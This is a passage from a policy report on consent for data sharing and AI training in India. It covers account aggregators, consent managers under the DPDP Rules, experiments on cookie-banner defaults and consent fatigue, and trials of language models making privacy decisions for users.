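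The Directions don't cover trained models either. If someone consented to training and the lender finished within the permitted month, they would not require the lender to discard the model when the month ended. If the lender trained without permission, it would have broken the rule on use, but the Directions specify no remedy for the model. Their remedies, such as inspection and cancellation of registration, apply to aggregators, so any penalty for the lender would have to come from its own regulator's other powers or, eventually, from the DPDP Act.

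### Who would notice

The aggregator cannot detect unauthorised training because it sees only the request, the consent and an encrypted package. The shopkeeper's bank knows when it released her data and to whom, and she can see the same in her list of consents. If she complains to the aggregator, it must answer within a month, after which she can go to the Reserve Bank. But if the lender uses her data internally without authorisation, there is no new request and she gets no notice, so she would have no reason to complain.

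Sahamati's enforcement concentrates on what happens before data is delivered. It screens companies when they join, reviews their consent screens, audits them at random and reports how often requests exceed the templates. In late 2024 it described its methods for detecting and deterring misuse as still "maturing". Its code relies on checklists and public dashboards and does not cover punishment. For some duties after delivery, it relies on data users to control themselves. For example, if a customer repays a loan early but does not revoke consent for monitoring, the lender's own systems must stop fetching data.

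People close to the design have recognised the need for stronger enforcement. *Give the account aggregator system a privacy upgrade* (Matthan, 2024) argues that software could enforce India's privacy law on the companies that use data from the network. Matthan, a lawyer who has worked on India's public digital systems, is a supporter who often cites account aggregators as a good example of building regulation into technology. Under the present rules, the lender receives a readable copy of the data. One remedy would be a clean room, a sealed computing environment in which approved code can use the data but nobody can copy it out.

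A financial regulator that inspected the lender could find out more than anyone in the network. It would need to compare the training data with the consent records, which state the purpose, expiry date and data life in machine-readable form. Few other kinds of consent leave such good evidence of what a person agreed to. The records make misuse easier to prove once someone has discovered it, but they don't make it easier to discover.

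### The case against the design

The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, published an early critique of account aggregators, Jain's *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Jain examined the rules and the aggregators' websites and test apps, and interviewed eleven people who had designed, adopted or criticised the system. Jain judged the aggregators by six principles drawn from feminist writing on sexual consent. Jain started from the view that data about people is closer to an extension of their bodies than to a resource, because decisions based on data can do bodily harm. For example, some people in India lost access to food rations after fingerprint checks failed.

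Jain concluded that aggregators were a notable improvement on existing ways of asking for consent but still had many weaknesses, often because their promoters expected them to work without changes to the surrounding system. The loan example supports this. The consent record is specific and revocable, and the main gaps lie outside it, in whether the applicant can realistically refuse and what the lender does later. But Jain studied the system before it was widely used, when India's data protection law was still a bill. The DPDP Act will fill some of these gaps from May 2027, and the templates have since dealt with some of the excessive requests.

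The study also records the designers' main argument for trusting intermediaries. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, argued in 2020 that these new companies would protect users because they would earn a small fee for moving data and have no interest in exploiting it. The claim about exploitation is plausible, since an aggregator that can't read or keep the data has little to exploit. But under the business model proposed at the time, the data user or the customer would pay for the data requested. An aggregator paid this way earns nothing when a customer refuses, and if lenders pay most of the fees, it has a commercial reason to make approval easy.

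The industry's most substantial response to worries about misuse has been self-regulation. In July 2023 Sahamati opened discussions on guardrails against unreasonable data fetches (The Paypers, 2023), and the first templates followed in 2024. They address the complaint that companies took too much data for too long. They do less about later use, because an aggregator can block a request for three years of statements but cannot stop the lender from training a model on its own computers.

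### Consent managers

The rules for consent managers put more weight on loyalty to the individual than those for account aggregators. Rule 4 of the DPDP Rules, in force since 13 November 2026, lets a company apply to the Data Protection Board for registration as a consent manager. According to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 4*, the Board can make inquiries before it decides, order a registered manager to correct a failing, and suspend or cancel its registration to protect the people it serves. The Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice (2026) summarises the conditions and duties, which are in the First Schedule to the Rules.

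An applicant to become a consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees (20 million), the same minimum the Reserve Bank requires of an account aggregator. It needs independent certification that its platform meets the Board's standards. After registration, it owes the individual a fiduciary duty, as a trustee would. It must be unable to read personal data that passes through its platform, and it may not subcontract its duties.

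A consent manager must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies whose consents it handles, and take steps to prevent conflicts arising from its directors' or senior managers' posts or financial interests in those companies. It must also publish the names of shareholders with more than 2 per cent. These rules would make it difficult for a large bank or AI developer to set up its own consent manager. The account aggregator Directions forbid an aggregator to run any other business, but contain no comparable rule of their own about directors' outside interests.

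For AI training, the most useful difference may be that Rule 4 contains no fixed list of purposes. If the shopkeeper's lender used a consent manager, it could ask her separately for consent to process her application and to train its models on her repayment history. She could accept one and refuse the other, and withdraw consent later from the same dashboard. Sahamati's ban on second consents would still rule out training on statements that came through an aggregator, but it would not cover the lender's own records of her loan.

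The consent manager must keep a record of every consent given, denied or withdrawn for at least seven years, and give the person a machine-readable copy if she asks. This would leave evidence of a refusal, which seldom exists today. The manager still couldn't check whether the lender had respected the refusal. It also couldn't negotiate the lender's terms, so its duty to act in her interest protects her less.

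Companies can also choose not to join a consent manager's platform. Economic Laws Practice reads the Act as leaving them free to manage consent through their own systems, and a registered manager handles consent only for companies that have joined. If a chatbot developer doesn't join, its users will still have to find the setting in the chatbot's own menus. A developer whose opt-out is hard to find has little commercial reason to put it on a shared dashboard.

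For now, a consent manager would have little to do, because companies' duty to seek consent starts only on 13 May 2027. The Board's procedures for inquiries and penalties start the same day, though it can already cancel a manager's registration. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the government opened the registration portal in mid-November 2026 and that the Board will publish a list of the companies it registers.

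By then, managers will need to have decided how to present companies' requests. Someone who uses a shopping site, a health app and a bank could see all their permissions in one place instead of searching three sets of menus. But Economic Laws Practice warns that if a manager merely copies each company's notices into a single dashboard, users will have just as much consent fatigue as before. The firm recommends plain-language summaries and separate controls for each purpose, though separate controls also give users more decisions to make.

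## Experiments on consent fatigue and default settings

A consent dashboard helps people only if they pay attention to it. Consent fatigue means that people pay less attention to each permission request as requests multiply. Most experimental evidence on it comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask web users to accept tracking. There are very few experiments on consent to AI training, and none appears to have compared opt-in with opt-out.

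### Cookie banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran the largest of these experiments on a live website. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, which applied each visitor's choice. In one test, visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with the boxes either all ticked in advance or all empty. Among those who accepted or refused everything, 83.55 per cent accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16 per cent when they were empty.

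Cookiebot, which supplies cookie banners, gave the researchers logs of about three million decisions on 2,000 other websites. Acceptance rates were 98.84 per cent with pre-ticked boxes and 5.59 per cent with unticked ones. The designs were not randomly assigned, but the gap is even wider.

When the shopping site offered equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined, but when accepting required ticking boxes, almost nobody did it. Most people seem to have taken whichever route needed the least effort, and neither rate measures what they wanted.

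*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight pop-up designs on 40 people in the United States. A browser extension inserted the pop-ups into sites that participants normally visited, and each person saw every design several times. The sample was small, and most participants were young and university-educated. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with American consumers recruited online. They browsed for a week while the extension enforced their choices wherever it could. With a neutral banner, they accepted all cookies 61 per cent of the time.

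| Change to the banner | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes already ticked instead of empty | Utz and colleagues | Acceptance of 83.55% instead of 0.16% |
| Box at bottom left instead of a bar across the top | Utz and colleagues | 37.1% of visitors responded instead of 2.9% |
| Link to the privacy policy | Utz and colleagues | No significant effect |
| "Reject all" moved behind an extra click | Nouwens and colleagues | Consent up 22–23 percentage points |
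| "Reject all" moved behind an extra click | Farronato and colleagues | Rejection down 17.8 points on assigned sites, 9.4 in ordinary browsing |
| Detailed options on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Consent down 8–20 points |
| "Accept all" listed first | Farronato and colleagues | Consent up by at most 3.8 points |
| Other buttons greyed out | Farronato and colleagues | Consent up by less than 2 points |

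Defaults and extra clicks change far more decisions than colours or the order of buttons. Regulators who want to protect choice should therefore focus most on how many clicks it takes to refuse and what happens if someone does nothing. In the American experiment, 52.2 per cent of participants believed that closing a banner without choosing meant rejecting cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance.

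*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) found that design mattered less. The researchers showed 228 people eight consent requests on news sites, telling them the study was about first impressions. Most participants agreed to every request. If people already accept out of habit, a manipulative design can do little to increase acceptance.

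People also rarely use detailed controls. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers that Nouwens and colleagues collected gave consent to a particular selection of purposes or companies, and 93.1 per cent of interactions never went beyond the first page. If a consent manager puts AI training on a second screen, few people are likely to find it. *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 designs on 1,109 people doing a shopping task. It recommends showing the options directly, blocking the page until the person answers, and keeping a button on screen for changing the answer later. A consent manager could provide such a button for many companies at once.

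### Why people stop paying attention

Part of the explanation is habituation. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of similar notices learns that a click makes them disappear, and stops reading. On the German site, half of those who answered a simple banner did so within four or five seconds of the page loading, and half of those who answered a longer list did so within seven or eight. In a follow-up survey, 44 of 61 people who had clicked said they did so because the notice annoyed them, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Very few visitors took the survey, so those proportions are only a rough guide.

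Careful reading also takes more time than most people would reasonably spend. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites with consent pop-ups. Where sites described the companies receiving data, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Accepting a consent request opens the page immediately, while misuse of the data might happen years later or never. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) cites earlier research in which people favoured immediate rewards over possible future risks. The link between consent and harm is even weaker with AI training, because someone harmed by a model's output would struggle to trace it to a permission they once gave.

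These mechanisms are plausible, but the most direct test of fatigue found no significant effect on what people chose. Farronato and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to see at most one banner every ten minutes and the rest to see at most one every hour. Participants had already seen banners for years, so a week with fewer of them may not have been enough to break the habit. Their attention could also have changed without changing their answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will choose differently as soon as they get fewer requests.

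The time people spend on banners is easier to calculate. The American participants visited 53 different sites a week and spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. If every site showed one, they would spend 389 seconds, or about six and a half minutes, on banners each week. The researchers value this time at $4, based on the average American wage.

Gathering the same 53 requests on a dashboard would make earlier answers easier to find and change, but answering them one by one would still take six and a half minutes a week, all in one sitting. The time falls only if one answer covers several requests. If the dashboard sorted the requests into five groups and the person spent 30 seconds on each group, the total would be two and a half minutes.

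Requests about AI training should be much rarer than cookie banners. If 40 companies each asked someone once a year, she could answer them all in about five minutes at the speed of a cookie banner, but she would understand little. Reading each request for two minutes would take her 80 minutes. If an intermediary described every request in the same short form, and this cut the reading time to 20 seconds each, she would need about 13 minutes. Clearer descriptions of training requests could therefore save her more effort than a shared screen.

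### Australia's attempt to simplify consent

Clearer descriptions are only useful if people understand them. The Australian government tested this for its Consumer Data Right, which lets people have a bank or another company share their records with a business of their choice, much as account aggregators do in India. Consumer Data Standards, the programme that sets consent-screen standards, worked with 290 consumers in three rounds of interviews, surveys and prototype tests between September and November 2022, using a personal finance app as the example.

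The simplified version no longer made people tick each type of data that the app needed. Researchers combined their measures into scores out of 100:

| Measure | Existing screens | Simplified screens |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering and voluntary | 63.32 | 52.81 |
| Informed and comprehensible | 74.10 | 66.31 |
| Trustworthy | 49.21 | 45.49 |
| Total | 62.21 | 54.87 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that simplification would not meaningfully affect comprehension or trust. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because a difference can fail to reach significance when too few people take part, and the researchers say they cannot establish cause and effect between the rounds. The scores also do not show that these simpler screens improved understanding.

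The large fall in the first measure has a more benign explanation. The old screens had a box for each type of data, but people could not continue unless they ticked them all. Removing the boxes lowered the score for control, although people had never really had that control. The same criticism applies to any consent screen where a loan applicant can untick a record that the lender requires.

The research also covered the reuse of de-identified data, a term several developers use for the bank and hospital records in their training sets. Participants were open to such reuse if it improved services, but understood little about the risks. They expected companies to delete their data by default. The researchers recommended making deletion the default and asking people to opt in to the reuse of de-identified data.

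They also found it useful that the scheme reminds people of their active consents every 90 days, but warned that a rigid schedule could tire people as more of them joined. They suggested combining reminders and giving people something to do in response, such as reviewing their consents.

### Experiments on AI training itself

Wildemann and Ambach ran the closest thing to a direct experiment on consent to AI training. In early 2026, 205 Swiss residents asked a chatbot about upcoming referendums and then decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw a label, modelled on food labels, that summarised where the model came from and how it protected privacy. They also randomly varied whether participants saw a dashboard where they set limits on the use of their data.

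Overall, 91.7 per cent of people agreed to donate, with rates between 90.0 and 93.3 per cent in the four groups. Neither the dashboard nor the label had a significant effect on donation rates. The dashboard did make people feel more in control, raising the average rating from 4.35 to 4.84 on a six-point scale, but the label didn't make them feel better informed.

Agreement was so high that no design could have increased it much. The researchers interpret a further statistical test as strong evidence that the features had no effect, but their estimate for the dashboard is compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them. The setting, a non-commercial Swiss project with a civic purpose, was also unusually favourable. About half of the participants came through personal contacts, university networks and LinkedIn. The donation was simulated, though participants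 learned this only afterwards.

The choices of the 102 people with a dashboard are more informative. Of these, 67.6 per cent allowed academic research only, and 59.8 per cent wanted the data deleted once the research ended, but 73.5 per cent were willing to share whole conversations. A yes-or-no question would have recorded almost all of them as consenting to training, without showing that most objected to commercial use.

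The procedure probably explains much of the contrast with the cookie experiment, where 1.3 per cent of answers were specific. The Swiss dashboard asked four questions that participants had to answer before they could continue. They answered once, after trying the chatbot, rather than 32 times while trying to read something else. People may be capable of setting terms for AI training if asked rarely and directly.

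No published experiment seems to have randomly set a chatbot's training switch to on or off, offered different payments for permission to train, or varied deceptive design in its settings. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* complain that training is on by default and that opt-outs are hard to find. One wondered whether OpenAI had intentionally broken scrolling for people who opted out. These complaints suggest designs to test but can't show how many decisions those designs change. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asks people about hypothetical cases in which ChatGPT conversations are shared, sometimes to train future models. Their answers can show what they consider acceptable, which may differ from what they agree to on a real screen.

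The nearest large-scale evidence on defaults concerns website owners. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries for machine-readable refusals of AI training. The refusal was present on 60 to 95 per cent of a web platform's or hosting company's sites when the company included it by default, and on at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on. This wasn't an experiment, and owners who care about AI training may prefer certain platforms, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by that alone. Many of the refusals were a platform's decision, which the owner may never have noticed.

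Experiments on money and privacy also find that the starting point matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Acquisti and colleagues gave shoppers one of two gift cards and offered to swap it for the other. Of those who started with an anonymous $10 card, 52.1 per cent kept it rather than take a $12 card that would link purchases to their name. Of those who started with the $12 card, only 9.7 per cent swapped it for the anonymous one. The price that people put on privacy clearly depends on whether they think they already have it. But a substantial minority of the shoppers may have had firm views, so the book-length argument built on such results, that consent law wrongly assumes people have stable and rational preferences, is too sweeping.

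*Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* describes a larger experiment on how much money people would accept for their Facebook data. An opt-out default lowered their valuations by 22 per cent compared with opt-in. Suggesting prices of $0 to $50 lowered them by 37 per cent compared with suggesting $50 to $100. Some groups were more easily influenced than others, so a default can affect whose data a company gets as well as how much. If developers paid for training data, they could pay less by choosing which prices to suggest. An intermediary that bargained for its members would therefore have good reason to suggest the prices itself.

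### Asking once and applying the answer everywhere

Supporters of intermediaries have a good reply to consent fatigue, which is to ask people once and apply the answer everywhere. For cookies, Farronato and colleagues estimated that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best possible site-by-site banner. Even people whose preferences varied between sites would benefit. In the survey, 62.4 per cent of participants preferred browser-level control to separate banners. Lin (2026), in a later version of *Designing Consent*, reports similar attitudes in a European sample.

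That gain comes mostly from saving time, so it supports asking people less often, whether they accept or refuse. The same calculations favour an "accept all" default among site-by-site banners, because most participants accepted cookies when nobody steered them. This may be the right default for minimising inconvenience, but it is a much weaker way of giving people a say, especially when half of them misunderstand what closing the banner does.

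Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, object that browser-level choices are too coarse, since people may want to share different data with different sites. They also point out that technology companies decide whether to support such signals. The experiment is limited on this point because its extension enforced choices itself, which an ordinary intermediary usually can't do.

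Meaningful consent is harder to get for AI training because consent is supposed to be specific, and people can't agree specifically to a purpose that hasn't been described yet. Kyi and colleagues argue that consent notices fail for generative AI because developers reuse data collected earlier for another purpose. A person who told an intermediary in 2020 to allow "product improvement" could not have considered whether that should include training a chatbot. Indian law would probably not accept that permission as consent to training.

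The objection is much weaker against a standing refusal, so a single answer applied everywhere is better suited to refusing than to consenting. People can sensibly decide that no company may train on their medical records, even if they don't know every model that might be built. Under an opt-in law, silence already counts as refusal, so this instruction mainly spares them the requests. In Europe, it could do more by passing on people's objections to companies.

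People could also set conditions, as the Swiss participants did. Someone might allow academic research, refuse commercial training and ask to be consulted about anything else. The intermediary would then ask them far fewer questions. But somebody has to decide whether a university project funded by an AI company counts as academic, and if the developer decides, the condition protects very little. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes giving such judgements to randomly selected assemblies, so a group's answer would replace the individual's.

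### AI assistants that consent for people

Nouwens and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people could leave detailed consent choices to a browser agent, to a program that predicts their decisions, or to a knowledgeable friend. Language models have made browser agents and predictive programs more practical.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can make decisions for someone who has described their preferences. They recruited 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States. Each wrote a short statement about privacy, typically in about eight minutes, and then decided whether various apps should have access to, for example, their location, contacts or camera. The researchers gave models the same requests and compared their answers with the participants' across 14,682 decisions.

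OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the individual's decision 66.49 per cent of the time without the person's privacy statement and 70.42 per cent of the time with it. In 10.43 per cent of all decisions made with the statement, the model granted access that the person had refused, and in 19.15 per cent it refused access that the person had granted. Agreement ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across individuals, and adding the statement made the model less accurate for some of them.

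Some of these mismatches were arguably the person's mistake. The researchers showed participants 611 cases in which they and the model had disagreed about whether to allow access, along with the model's reasons. Participants sided with the model in 48.61 per cent of them, but only 27.27 per cent did so where they had refused access and the model had allowed it. Counting these changes of mind in the model's favour, the researchers estimate that it succeeded in 79 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task. However, the fluency of the model's explanations may itself have swayed people.

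If errors were as common for AI training as for phone permissions, an assistant handling requests from 40 companies would grant about four permissions that its user would have refused. This is only an illustration, since phone permissions are more familiar and easier to reverse. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, although a better model can't recover a preference that someone never expressed. Newer models weren't consistently better in this experiment either. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of users on 78 per cent of tasks, compared with 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

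*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an assistant that would handle routine requests, refer difficult ones to its user, and let the user review the decisions it made alone. This design depends on accurate estimates of the assistant's uncertainty. Groschupp and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence was higher on questions where more users agreed with its answer, but GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to user agreement. An assistant could avoid this problem by asking its user to confirm every "yes", which would be slower but would prevent the errors that people minded most.

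*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) warns against reducing fatigue in ways that weaken people's awareness of, and control over, decisions made for them. Users who never check their assistant's log are no better informed than users who click "accept". Companies would also have an incentive to word their requests so that the assistant approves them. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to trick the model, so their error rates apply only to honest requests.

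### How far the cookie findings apply to AI training

The effect of defaults is the finding most likely to carry over to consent for AI training. It appears among web shoppers, people pricing their Facebook data and website owners refusing AI training. When a chatbot company asks users to confirm a switch already set to "allow", as Anthropic did in 2025, it uses a design that has had large effects elsewhere. The size of the effect is much harder to predict than its direction, because people may think more carefully about a one-off question on their private conversations than about a banner on a shopping site.

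Acceptance rates from one setting may not hold in another, because they depend on who is asking and why. They ranged from almost zero on the German site with unticked boxes to more than 90 per cent in the Swiss study. A company can't cite the Swiss result as evidence that people welcome commercial training, since most participants who were given the option to exclude it did so.

Mistakes about training are also harder to undo. Someone who regrets accepting cookies can delete them and refuse next time, but opting out of training doesn't change existing models. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in consent, separate from consent to use an AI feature, with periodic renewal. Renewal lets people reconsider, but brings back some of the repeated requests that intermediaries are supposed to reduce.

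A chatbot company could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by running an experiment. It could ask new users whether it may train on their data, with no option preselected, and randomly vary how the request describes the purpose. A month later, it could ask them what they had agreed to.

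## Usage records and surveys of India's account aggregators

India's account aggregators have handled hundreds of millions of consents, but most smartphone users in the latest national survey had never heard of them. Neither the usage records nor the surveys cover AI training. If lenders added a training request to their existing consent screens, people would probably respond to it as they do to the current requests.

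### What the totals count

By 30 October 2026, India's account aggregator network had processed 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data shares, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). Its 16 aggregators connected 177 data holders, such as banks, with 1,212 data users, such as lenders.

That is about 11 shares per consent. Sahamati's *Ecosystem Dashboard* counts successful deliveries of data from linked accounts, so someone who shares three accounts once may add three to the total. But people would have to share an average of 11 accounts at a time for this to explain the whole ratio. Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2025), a presentation to lenders, also advises against combining several banks in one consent, because the whole request fails if one bank doesn't deliver. Most of the ratio therefore probably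 comes from repeated fetches under the same consent.

A small fraction of consents could produce this average. Suppose 90 of every 100 consents are for loan applications, with one fetch each, and the other ten are for personal finance apps. Those ten would need about 104 fetches each to bring the average up to 11.3. Sahamati's template for such apps allows 45 fetches a month, so they could reach that number in less than two and a half months. A customer who approved a finance app once and forgot about it could add more than 500 shares in a year, so the 7 billion shares are a poor measure of how often people exercise control.

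Finance apps had 59.6 million users by June 2026, according to Sahamati figures reported in IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). Lenders also fetch data repeatedly. Of the 16 lenders covered in Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined* (2026), 12 had set up monitoring of borrowers through the network and seven used it to collect debts.

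Lending is still the main use. In the year to March 2026, aggregators helped lenders make an estimated 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). These made up 11.8 per cent of retail and small-business loans by number and 8.4 per cent by value. Sahamati makes these estimates by surveying lenders and scaling up the results. The lenders surveyed for the first half of that year accounted for 63.6 per cent of lending consents.

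Many people share their records without getting a loan. Sahamati's monthly counts add up to about 250 million consents in the same year. If lending accounted for 65 per cent of them, as it did the year before, lenders obtained records under more than four consents for every loan they made. Some borrowers will have given several consents for one loan, and monitoring needs a separate consent, but the gap is so wide that many consents must have come from applicants whom lenders turned down or who rejected the offer.

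Nobody publishes a reliable count of the people who use account aggregators. The Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework* reports that 223 million users had linked accounts by the end of September 2025, but this is probably a count of accounts, and one person can link several. Sahamati's dashboard shows 253 million linked accounts three months later, with about 10 million added each month, which gives almost exactly the same figure for September. By October 2026 linked accounts had reached 338 million, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*.

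### The missing figures on refusal and withdrawal

Rates of refusal, withdrawal and expiry would be better evidence of people's control than any of these totals, but nobody appears to publish them. Sahamati's dashboard counts a consent only when the data has reached the company that asked for it, so rejected requests are left out. Consents that are later withdrawn stay in the cumulative total.

If, for example, applicants rejected 2 per cent of requests for data to assess a loan but 30 per cent of requests to monitor their accounts afterwards, that would be good evidence that they distinguish between purposes. A low withdrawal rate would be harder to interpret, because people might be satisfied or might not know they can withdraw consent.

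The closest published figure to a refusal rate is the fulfilment rate, the proportion of consents that end with the lender receiving the data. Sahamati puts it at 65 to 70 per cent, up from an earlier range of 35 to 40 per cent. The failures may include refusals, abandoned registrations, mistyped passwords and banks whose systems don't respond. Customers refuse at most about a third of requests if the rate covers all of them, but it doesn't measure refusal if it covers only requests that customers have approved. Sahamati expects better data quality to help raise the rate above 90 per cent, so it apparently blames technology for most failures.

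With little extra work, the industry could publish better figures, such as the number of people who reached the consent screen and pressed "reject", broken down by purpose. Aggregators have to process each rejection and withdrawal, and Sahamati already encourages lenders to track 21 events between the request and the delivery of data.

### What smartphone users told CGAP

The best surveys of the public come from CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank. CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* describes a nationally representative survey of about 2,000 smartphone users between November 2023 and January 2024. CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* gives the main results of a comparable survey of 1,860 people that CGAP and Sahamati ran between September and November 2024.

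| Measure | 2023–24 | 2024 | Same base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of account aggregators | 12% | 30% | Not quite: the 2024 figure leaves out people who had used one for a loan |
| Willing to share data for better loan offers | 18% | 30% | Yes |
| Would consider doing so | 15% | 41% | Yes |
| Had applied for a loan in the past 18 months | 21% | 20% | Yes |
| Recalled being offered an aggregator | 29% | 38% | Yes, loan applicants |
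| Recalled using one | 10% | 21% | Yes, loan applicants |

The difference in the base for awareness matters little. People who had used an aggregator for a loan made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the 2024 sample. Even if all of them had heard of aggregators, including them would raise awareness to about 33 per cent. Awareness still rose a great deal within a year.

CGAP's headline figure for 2024, 71 per cent willing to consider sharing data in exchange for better loan offers, combines the 30 per cent who were willing with the 41 per cent who would only consider it. The equivalent figure for the earlier survey is 33 per cent. CGAP first published "about 20%" for that survey, which covered only the willing. As CGAP summarises it, the question in both surveys included a benefit but no risk. People might answer differently if asked whether a lender may keep their records or train a model on them.

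In the earlier survey, 73 per cent of those unwilling to use an aggregator said they weren't comfortable using a third party, and 44 per cent were uncomfortable sharing financial data online. This is a problem for consent intermediaries of every kind, because their designers expect an independent company to increase trust in the exchange, but many of these respondents saw it as one more company handling their data. By late 2024, the main reasons for unwillingness were not understanding the process and not knowing anyone who had used it. CGAP's summary gives no new figure for discomfort with third parties, so this discomfort may just have become less prominent.

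Awareness was also uneven. CGAP (2025) reports that 35 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women had heard of aggregators in 2024. Both figures had risen, but the gap had grown from three percentage points to ten. Awareness was 35 per cent among people with at least an upper secondary education and 18 per cent among those with less. Women received 19.8 per cent of the loans that participating lenders made through aggregators in the year to March 2026, though that share may reflect the Indian credit market as a whole more than aggregators themselves.

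People don't always know which system they have used. More than 25 per cent of respondents in 2024 reported sharing data with a personal finance app through a "consent-based process". Among India's several hundred million smartphone users, that share would be well over 100 million people, but aggregators had linked only 120 million accounts for all purposes by December 2024. Sahamati later counted 59.6 million users of such apps. Some respondents were probably thinking of an ordinary app permission.

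The surveys provide less evidence about whether people understand the terms of their consent. Sahamati's *Customer Awareness and Perceptions of the AA Framework* summarises early results from 1,200 respondents in the second survey. It describes the options on how long to share data and how to revoke consent as "insufficiently understood", but gives no percentage. Many borrowers may therefore not know about the controls that make the consent record better than a signed paper form.

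These results are also getting old. Going by Sahamati's monthly figures, the network had handled at most about 150 million consents when the second survey ended in November 2024, so at least three-quarters of all consents came later. A survey in 2026 would probably find much higher awareness, but no newer survey of the general public exists to confirm this. CGAP surveyed 274 people in August and September 2025, but all of them already used personal finance apps. *Personal Financial Management Tools Can Boost Financial Health in India* reports that 85 per cent of them felt better able to manage their money. The survey had no comparison group, and the published results don't cover what users understood about consent.

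### Studies of how Indians understand consent

Two academic studies of very different groups help to fill that gap. *Nobody should control the end user* (Athar, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 428 Indian internet users in May and June 2024 about cookie banners and the DPDP Act. It recruited volunteers through social media, personal networks and emails to universities, so the sample was more educated than the population. Even so, nearly half reported difficulty finding or using the "reject" option. Although 82.2 per cent called themselves privacy-conscious about their browsing history, many didn't take steps to protect it, such as rejecting cookies.

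The researchers also showed participants ten clauses of the Act that favour the state or weaken people's rights. Participants were more accepting of exemptions for national security than of a clause discouraging lawsuits against the government. Many of the 143 written comments expressed distrust of the government's intentions and its ability to look after data. People who distrust the state may not be reassured that a government board has registered the consent manager holding their permissions. The study can't show how common such distrust is, because people who volunteer for a survey on data protection are likely to have stronger views than most.

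Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues, in *I Just Press Allow*, interviewed 50 people in and around Indian cities who had recently started using smartphones. Relatives and local helpers, such as the shopkeeper who set up the phone, often made privacy decisions for them. Participants worried about visible dangers like fraud and phone theft, and had incomplete or mistaken ideas about what apps collect. Many consented to apps they didn't trust, which the researchers call "resigned consent". The sample wasn't representative, and the interviews weren't about account aggregators.

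If a woman's nephew handles her phone, a dashboard of permissions may give control to him. That could be an improvement if he is careful and knows what she wants. But the consent record would still identify her as the person who decided, and neither a lender nor an aggregator could tell that he had. Official designs assume that each person decides alone, so usage records may overstate individual choice most among people with the least internet experience.

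### Why so many people consent to something they haven't heard of

A minority of smartphone users can generate a very large number of consents, especially if they apply to several lenders. People may also use an aggregator without noticing it, because its screen can appear inside the lender's app. The high volume may also reflect convenience, steering by lenders, and credit that depends on consent.

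There is good evidence that people find account aggregators convenient. Without one, a borrower typically has to upload bank statements as PDFs or share an online banking password, which is much riskier. In CGAP's second survey, 85 per cent of those who had used the consent-based process for a loan rated it good or very good, and 69 per cent of those who used it for finance apps said convenience motivated them. A person can reasonably choose the easier and safer route without knowing what the industry calls it. But preferring this way of sending bank records doesn't imply approval of everything the lender might do with them.

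A September 2025 presentation by Sahamati is also direct evidence that the industry encourages steering. In it, Sahamati advised lenders to make aggregators "the default option for data collection", train their sales staff and pay them incentives for adoption. It also told lenders to explain aggregators to customers before redirecting them, so that fewer would drop out. Some of this is ordinary promotion of a safer product, and Sahamati also told lenders to respect the limits on what they request. But the experiments on default settings suggest that such a design would raise consent whatever people think of the terms. A handful of companies also decide how most borrowers encounter the request. According to Sahamati, the five lenders that used aggregators most obtained 62.9 per cent of lending consents between April and September 2025.

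The evidence that people must consent to get credit is more mixed. One-fifth of respondents who had shared bank data for a loan told CGAP that doing so was a prerequisite. The most common motives were higher loan amounts and better interest rates. Sahamati notes that lenders often need no bank data for small personal loans, and ask for it when an applicant wants a larger loan or doesn't qualify otherwise. So most borrowers may have had some choice, though an applicant who needs the larger loan might not feel that they do.

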